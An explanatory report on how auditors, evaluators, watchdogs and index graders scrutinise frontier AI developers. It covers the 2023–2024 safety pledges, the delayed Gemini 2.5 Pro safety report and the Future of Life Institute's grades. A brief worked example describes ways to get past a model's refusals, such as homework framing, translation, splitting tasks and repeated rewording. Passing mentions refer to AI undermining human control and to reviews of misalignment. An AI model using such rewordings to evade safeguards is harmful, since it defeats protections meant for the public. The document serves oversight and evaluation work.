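# How safety-focused companies and outside critics hold frontier AI developers to account

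## Who checks frontier AI developers, and by what means

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so outsiders have good reason to ask what the models can do, how they fail and whether the safeguards work. The developers hold most of the evidence. They run the tests, choose what to publish and write up the results.

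Outside assessors, who may be individuals or organizations, test a developer's models or examine its safety claims. Watchdogs and campaign groups also scrutinize developers, mostly using public information. Few of these outsiders have any legal power over the companies. They rely on their expertise, whatever access developers grant them, and an audience willing to listen.

### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

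Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons to doubt self-assessment. The first is that developers cannot foresee every risk their systems pose to others, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. The second is that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from the release, so its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Some of the paper's 48 authors may have an interest in this argument, because they work at organisations that would carry out the audits it recommends. But the same problem has occurred in other industries, and the paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where commercial pressure and too much self-certification overrode safety concerns.

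More openness would help only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues accept that some details should stay confidential and that others mean little without an expert to interpret them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. That may well be true, but readers who cannot see the withheld material cannot tell whether it is dangerous or just embarrassing to the company. An outsider could address this by reading the confidential evidence and publishing a conclusion. There is some sign that outside testing works. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

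The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, is more reserved. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) treats outside work as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement, because internal teams know their systems best and few outside organisations can yet do rigorous work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more fundamental doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If so, the science does not yet support talk of "auditing", and insiders are not much better placed than outsiders to judge the risk.

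### The documents that outsiders check

Much outside scrutiny starts from a document the developer has written, such as its safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks typically work in two stages. First, staff test whether a model has crossed a threshold, for example by giving substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

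The developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. System cards vary a great deal, and Brundage and colleagues found that some omit the methods or the names of the outside evaluators whose work they cite.

A risk report goes further than a system card because it is a written argument that the company's models pose a stated level of risk. A reviewer can therefore accept the conclusion but dispute a step in the argument. METR did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreeing that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finding it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

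Many safety promises are voluntary commitments, which companies make publicly without any law requiring them to. Companies can easily break them, but outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the text of its commitments. Some promises have since become legal requirements, notably under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

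### Who the outsiders are

METR is a nonprofit evaluator that measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' arguments about risk. METR says it is funded by donations, refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies and has never taken funding from the companies themselves. It does, though, use large amounts of free model access that the companies supply. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it needs to maintain working relationships with the firms it assesses.

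Watchdog groups have less to lose by offending AI companies, but they usually have less access to information. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, monitors AI companies for broken promises and cut corners. It takes no direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors or from their leaders. Its director, Tyler Johnston, has described on the Future of Life Institute Podcast how it borrows tactics from animal rights watchdogs. The Future of Life Institute itself campaigns for limits on AI development. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and it grades companies' safety practices. Groups like this are open about the outcome they want, so readers can allow for that when they read their grades.

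Some outsiders sell their services. Irregular, a security company, tests AI models for developers, including the models' ability to hack. Schellman, an audit firm with a background in accounting and compliance, announced in 2024 that it had become the first body the American accreditation board ANAB approved to certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI (Schellman, 2024). Anthropic, one of its clients, received its certificate in January 2025.

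Anthropic, a frontier developer that calls itself safety-focused, is also one of the critics. Its entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), describes a public benefit corporation dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. Its staff understand rival models in ways few outsiders can, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's systems. But Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises and could benefit commercially from stricter rules or a rival's bad press, so its statements about itself and others need the same checking as anyone else's.

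Critics outside a company can still have conflicts of interest, meaning ties of money, access, career or competition that could bias their judgment. Their beliefs and social circles can also raise suspicions of bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a grave risk.

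### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use the terms verification, evaluation and audit loosely. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. In an audit, which draws on both, a qualified outsider uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against stated criteria.

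Suppose a company announces that its model refuses 99% of requests for help breaking into computer networks. Its staff wrote 1,000 such requests, and the model refused 990.

To verify the claim, an assessor would ask for the 1,000 requests, the recorded answers and the scoring rule, then run the test again. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reruns often expose scoring mistakes, or a model whose answers shift with small changes of wording. If the model again refuses about 990 of the requests, the claim holds for that list. If the requests were a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate across that pool would be about 98.2% to 99.5%.

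An evaluator would write new requests instead of using the company's list. The evaluator might present a request as a student's homework, write it in another language, or split the task into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose the model now refuses only 85%. The company's 99% could still be accurate, because the two figures describe different sets of requests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a score on a test set predicts performance on similar questions from that set, but real use isn't drawn from any such set. Persistence also matters. If every rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 of them would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Even if an evaluator fails to get past a safeguard, someone else might succeed.

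An auditor would examine how the company arrived at the figure and how it used it. The company's safety framework might require 99% refusal before release and a new test after every update. The auditor would read the records, interview staff and check whether the safeguard runs in every product, including versions that only employees use. The audit might find that the 99% was correct on launch day, but that the company has since broken its own rule by updating the model four times without repeating the test.

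Audits differ in depth, though, and a certificate can cover less than a reader assumes. ISO 42001 sets requirements for a company's management system, including who is responsible, how staff assess risk, and what they monitor. It does not regulate what the AI produces, as the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security industry group, explains. The certifying body reviews documents and design, then how the management system operates, and returns for surveillance reviews within a three-year cycle. Anthropic (2025) fairly described Schellman's certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing risk. But a customer would learn from such a certificate only that the company in the example has a procedure for testing refusals, not whether the rate is 99% or 85%. Brundage and colleagues judge that fuller audits did not yet exist at the end of 2025, and they propose a scale of levels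 for them.

### How a finding can change what a company does

An outsider who finds a problem usually cannot order the developer to fix it, so the finding has to reach someone whose opinion, money or authority the developer cares about.

Watchdogs most often pressure companies through their reputations, which takes fewer resources than any other method. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies that made safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept them. Such publicity requires neither access to the companies nor their permission, but it works only on companies that care about being named publicly.

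Customers and insurers can give developers a financial reason to accept outside assessment. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who carried out an assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. Schellman sells such assessments, but the point about scope is sound, because a favourable report on a narrow question can be mistaken for a general endorsement. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to win contracts more easily, and insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. These are mostly forecasts about a market that has barely formed, and some insurers currently exclude harms from AI altogether.

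Outside criticism can also influence developers through their own staff, though less visibly. An employee who has argued unsuccessfully for a delay can cite an outside report that reaches the same view, which managers may find harder to dismiss than an internal memo. Developers also compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom care a good deal about how their employer handles risk.

Legislators can turn a finding into a rule for every company. In June 2025 The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, joined The Midas Project in publishing a dossier on OpenAI and urged lawmakers and regulators to treat the company more warily. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would set up oversight outside the companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that it would also create a market for independent verification and draw safety expertise out of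 the firms, where most of it is now. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying SB 53, a state law, to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The standard of care for deploying frontier AI is unsettled, so a credible audit could help a company show in court that it took reasonable precautions, and a warning it ignored could help the other side. Companies can use the courts too, and OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project. Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties where a statute lets them. Governments also put pressure on companies without a statute. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

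### Five questions to ask of any outside check

Brundage and colleagues, surveying practice up to December 2025, found that most evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees. At the other end of the range, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October 2026. The developer usually decides how much access evaluators get. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, describes access to models before release as something companies have provided voluntarily, which means they can stop providing it.

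Brundage and colleagues attribute the failure of Enron's auditors partly to audit firms getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors would also have only a few large clients. METR refuses company money, which removes the most obvious tie to developers, but it still depends on them for access. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. It conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

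Redaction is the removal of non-public information from a report before publication, usually at the developer's request. Editorial independence is the assessor's freedom to publish conclusions without the developer's approval. A developer with broad contractual rights over a report can still redact less than one with narrow rights. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but redacted nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact only non-public information, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to tell readers about the removal.

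A finding may have no force beyond publicity. In other cases, a contract or the company's own policy may require a response, a certifying body may be able to withhold its certificate, or a law may impose a penalty.

The hardest question to answer is what an assessment changed, because companies revise their policies and delay their models for many reasons and seldom credit a critic. A fix released a week after a report may have been in progress for months. The best evidence combines a specific flaw that the assessor described, a correction that matches it, and either an acknowledgement from the company or a record of what it had planned to do before the report.

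## The pledges of 2023 and 2024 and who checked them

Before any American law required frontier developers to test their models and report the results, governments asked them to promise to do so. Leading companies made one set of promises to the White House in July 2023 and another at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set came with an inspector or a penalty, so academics, journalists and campaigners checked compliance, mostly from public documents.

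### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, ranging from safety testing to research on climate change. Many are too vague to check. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the document does not define what counts as empowering one.

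A few clauses are firmer. The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. That meant "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty schemes.

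Even these clauses are open to dispute. The promise to publish reports has no deadline, and in the July version it applies only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If that means the frontier as of July 2023, the promise covers nearly every major model since, but if the frontier moves as models improve, it covers only a model that beats all its rivals. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. SB 53 covers some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its pledge has lapsed, and the document names nobody to decide whether it has.

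At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House document, and the others included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, sets one deadline. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Some developers have since weakened this kind of promise.

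Paragraph VIII, which later caused trouble for Google, commits companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore comply by saying so. Paragraph VII commits companies to public transparency about all this, except where they judge that disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

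### Scoring the White House pledges

The most thorough check of the 2023 pledges came two years later, when *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen signatories. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, had no inside access and needed no company's permission to publish. An earlier check by MIT Technology Review relied on asking the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied.

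Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored one point if its documents showed it had done what the question described, and zero if they fell short or the search found nothing.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, producing 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 363 pairs (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but about half of all the answers were yes, so two people who guessed yes that often would have agreed about half the time by chance. The many disagreements show that applying the pledges takes a lot of judgment.

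The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. None of the sixteen companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because Forum members got two of the 30 points through their membership, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Those two points are worth about 7 percentage points, so most of the gap remains without them.

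Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the average is the 17% in the paper's abstract or the 23% in its results. The two figures differ because of Palantir. The researchers did not consider it a frontier developer, so they gave it full marks by default in the detailed scores, which produces 23%. Counting it as zero produces 17%. The highest average, 92% for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, is also much higher because of default scoring, which gave full marks to companies whose main models made no audio or images.

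### One company, one commitment

Google's score for protecting model weights shows how the method works. The commitment breaks down into three questions.

| What Google promised | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights in a secure environment | No information about the security of Gemini's weights | 0 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | No clear indication of one covering Gemini | 0 |
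| Limit access to staff who need it | A description of access controls for necessary personnel | 1 |

Google therefore scored one out of three, or 33%. It received both zeros because the researchers found no disclosure, but it may well have had both protections for its weights. If it had published a page describing them, its score on this commitment would have risen to 100% and its total from 23 points to 25, level with OpenAI, without any change to its security. A company could also publish such a page, let the programme lapse and keep its points.

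The method therefore favours companies that publish more about themselves and penalises those that stay quiet, even for good reasons. Silence is easiest to justify on security, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most of the commitments never obliged companies to publish anything. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored two out of three on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

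Google's single point is also questionable. The rubric requires access controls specific to model weights, and the researchers' note on Google does not mention weights. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it limited cloud infrastructure access to employees who needed it, but got zero because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Because there are only three questions, one such judgment changes a company's score by 33 percentage points.

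The rubric could also be generous because the researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies averaged only 34% for rewarding outside reports of flaws, and eight scored zero. These low scores are probably better evidence of broken promises than the figure for weight security, because a bug bounty works only if researchers know about it, so a company that has one has good reason to advertise it.

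### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". When Fortune asked about the missing report, a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published one. They compared the release with the White House and Seoul pledges and concluded that Google had apparently broken them. Google did not answer their questions about whether British or American government testers had seen the model.

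Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had given TechCrunch a different explanation on 3 April. Doshi said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card, Google's name for its safety document, would come with the full launch. But by then Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it expanded the card with a 17-page document reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new version mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

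The dispute resumed on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty UK parliamentarians had signed it, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the number later rose to 63. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of releasing the model without the transparency that paragraph VIII requires, and calls this "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to disclose which outside testers had tested each model and when.

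PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, so it had reason to argue its case forcefully. Its UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group knew of other apparent violations and had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. The letter also slightly overstates the delay, putting the model card "a month later" when PauseAI's own timeline shows about three weeks.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside groups, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

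Google's defence on timing is reasonable, because it did publish a safety report and neither the White House document nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for one. Calling the release "experimental" is a weaker excuse, because the White House promise covers "public releases" and anyone could use the model. A report published three weeks after the release is also little help to someone deciding whether to use the model on the first day.

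The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background note to the letter, says that Google broke only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but explicitly broke its promise to explain the role of outsiders. Google's defenders could reply that paragraph VIII has no deadline either and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. Even so, Google had declined to answer a direct question about this in April, and its published documents still named no testers, which is hard to call an explanation.

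The names Google gave TIME are the clearest result of the episode. They answered a specific complaint, and Google's admission about the British institute revealed something the model card had left out. But Google gave the names to a magazine, after five months of questions, and said it had been keeping its commitments all along. In its statements to Fortune and TIME, Google accepted none of the letter's three demands. It is unclear whether the letter affected how Google released later models.

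### Whether a pledge without a penalty is worthless

After the Gemini release, Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that lawmakers would have to enforce transparency rules if developers kept falling short.

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report for it when PauseAI's letter came out. Four developers had also agreed at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let government officials test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a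 Politico report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024.

Pledges can do harm if they make government action seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. In the UK, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. Kyle became the minister responsible for technology, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation. In August, members of Parliament were still writing to Google to ask for this information.

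A written promise does, however, give critics a fixed text to measure conduct against. Google could otherwise have treated a late safety report as its own business, but because it had signed the Seoul commitments, reporters and parliamentarians could point to a paragraph and ask whether it had complied. The wording also limits what critics can hold a company to. The 2023 pledge covers only models beyond the frontier, and OpenAI relied on much the same distinction in its answer about GPT-4.1.

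The Seoul promise with a deadline seems to have worked better. In May 2024, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that people talked as though only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety plans. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from at least ten of the sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Some might have published one anyway, and The Midas Project found that most signatories did not keep the promise in full. Still, several companies that had no framework when they signed produced one within a year without being legally required to.

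So a pledge without a penalty can be useful if it names a document and a date and somebody checks. A fine for breaking the promise about empowering safety teams would achieve little, because no court could tell when a company had broken it. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments precisely, fitting them to what each company does, and requiring a public progress report, for example after six months. Those changes would help regulators as much as campaigners. But even when a pledge is precise, critics can only embarrass a company that breaks it, and the company can accept the bad press if it expects to gain more from an early launch.

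### Who still keeps track in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to publish a regular, clause-by-clause check of either set of pledges. Wang and colleagues released their scores and search scripts so that others could repeat the work, but their evidence stops at the end of 2024, before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's 77% therefore includes a point for reporting its safety evaluations and does not reflect the delay in reporting them for that model.

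The Midas Project's tracker covers the Seoul promises, though it is unclear whether the group still updates it. METR's list shows which companies have published a framework, but not whether they follow it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additional signatories in February 2025, but does not assess whether any of them kept their commitments.

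Broader measures have partly filled the gap, including the Future of Life Institute's grades and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the average transparency score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall suggests that the pledges did little to keep companies open, but it does not prove that companies broke them, because the index covers matters that the pledges barely touch, such as training data and computing power. In September 2026 several of the same companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments with the White House, this time with a role for outside auditors.

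Anthropic has published its own record, a page that matches each of its commitments to the steps it says it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend the format to other developers, but they do not accept the page as proof that Anthropic kept its promises. They gave Anthropic a zero on their question about limiting access to model weights, because its published policy described access controls without saying that they applied to the weights.

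## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index grades companies on whether their safety practices are good enough, including practices they never promised, whereas Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they had done what they promised the White House. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published the first edition in late 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which is the only pressure it has, since the grades carry no legal force. The graders see only the internal information that companies choose to send or that leaks.

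### How the institute produces the grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Staff chose them based on the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026, and on which companies were still investing in frontier systems. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably explains why France's Mistral was added. China's DeepSeek stayed for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten.

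The institute sorts 37 indicators into six domains:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders before release.
- Current harms combines scores on safety benchmarks with privacy, documented incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks covers how well a company's framework identifies, measures and reduces risks, and whom it makes responsible for them.
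- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers what a company publishes, which voluntary codes it has joined and how it lobbies.

Staff gathered public documents, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and China's Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

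Seven unpaid outside experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the campaign group Encode. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using written descriptions of each grade. In governance, for example, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", and an F means the company has no credible accountability framework. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator counted within a domain.

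The institute converts the experts' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus sign adds 0.3 and a minus sign subtracts it. Staff average the experts' grades in each domain, then average the six domain scores to get the overall score.

### The grades of July 2026

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta got a D+ (1.32), and Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each got a D-. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

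The lowest grades were for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and had earned their grades mainly through research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

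These grades partly reflect how much proof the reviewers expect. In the institute's press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), Russell asks companies to prove that they can cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, a figure he takes from requirements for nuclear reactors. No AI company could offer such proof today, so a reviewer who insisted on it would have to give low grades to careful and careless companies alike.

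The reviewers also found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed in its survey response that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" of the model.

### What the weighting does

Anyone can roughly check an overall score from the published domain grades. This is the calculation for Anthropic.

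| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average of the six domains | | C+ | 2.55 |

The result is 0.11 below the published 2.66 because the institute appears to round scores down when it converts them to letters. An overall score of 2.66 is almost a B- (2.7), but the institute reports it as a C+ (2.3). It seems to round the domain scores down in the same way.

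Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, each of the four on existential safety would count for about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing for about 1.7%. This lowers Anthropic's score, since existential safety is its worst domain and information sharing its best. Giving all 37 indicators equal weight would raise its score from 2.55 to 2.68, and leaving out existential safety would raise it to 2.80, a B-.

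The weighting hardly affects the order at the top, though. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is always better than Meta's. A reader who doesn't believe in existential risk could drop that domain and still get the same top four. The order is fragile further down, where only 0.01 separates Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

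### How the grades have moved

The first edition covered six companies. The table shows the three editions since then. Its figures for 2025 come from two Future of Life Institute reports, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the December edition, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
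| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Some of these changes mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, which put it just under the 2.3 boundary, and one passage of the July 2026 report still lists its grade as a C+. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, and it is hard to believe that its safety practices changed that much in both directions. The institute also adjusted its method for the latest edition, adding two indicators on current harms that cover major incidents and military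 use, and one new reviewer joined the panel.

Meta rose from sixth place in December to fourth in July 2026. It would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, the two companies just ahead of it in December, both fell below that level. Meta's score did improve a little, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and more testing.

xAI's fall is more informative. The reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and complained of "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less to credit.

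The letter grades can also fail to reflect a change that reviewers cared about. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause development unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in December to a B- in July. Reviewers had praised the framework's detail, thresholds and provision for outside review, and they seem to have given those more weight than the weaker promise.

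### What the index has changed

The survey responses are the only result that clearly comes from the index, since companies wrote them at the institute's request. They contain information that was otherwise hard to find. OpenAI, for instance, said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although SB 53 now obliges it to report some. Google DeepMind and Meta described whistleblowing rules they had not fully published.

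In the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now respond, compared with almost none at first, and said "It shows that they care." But the number of respondents did not grow between the last two editions, with five of eight companies responding in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026. Answering the survey is also one of the index's indicators, so companies may be responding partly to protect their grade. Tegmark has a stake in the index's success, and the article does not name a company that changed a decision because of it.

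It is much harder to credit the index with Meta's new framework. SB 53 had recently taken effect, European rules were approaching, and the institute itself links the latest round of framework updates to those legal deadlines. The reviewers also mention a change of leadership at Meta. The index may have given someone at Meta a useful list of gaps, but the company has not acknowledged this, and no record of its earlier plans shows it.

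The pressure has also clearly failed in some cases. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment despite three editions of low grades for existential safety, and the reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had backed away from theirs too. In December 2025 the institute noted that Z.ai said it was developing a plan for existential risk. By July Z.ai was still leaving the matter to the Chinese government, an approach the reviewers called "complete passivity". Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that without regulation, competition overrides safety precautions. If he is right, a report card alone shouldn't be expected to accomplish much, at least where safety would mean falling behind a rival.

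### Objections to the index

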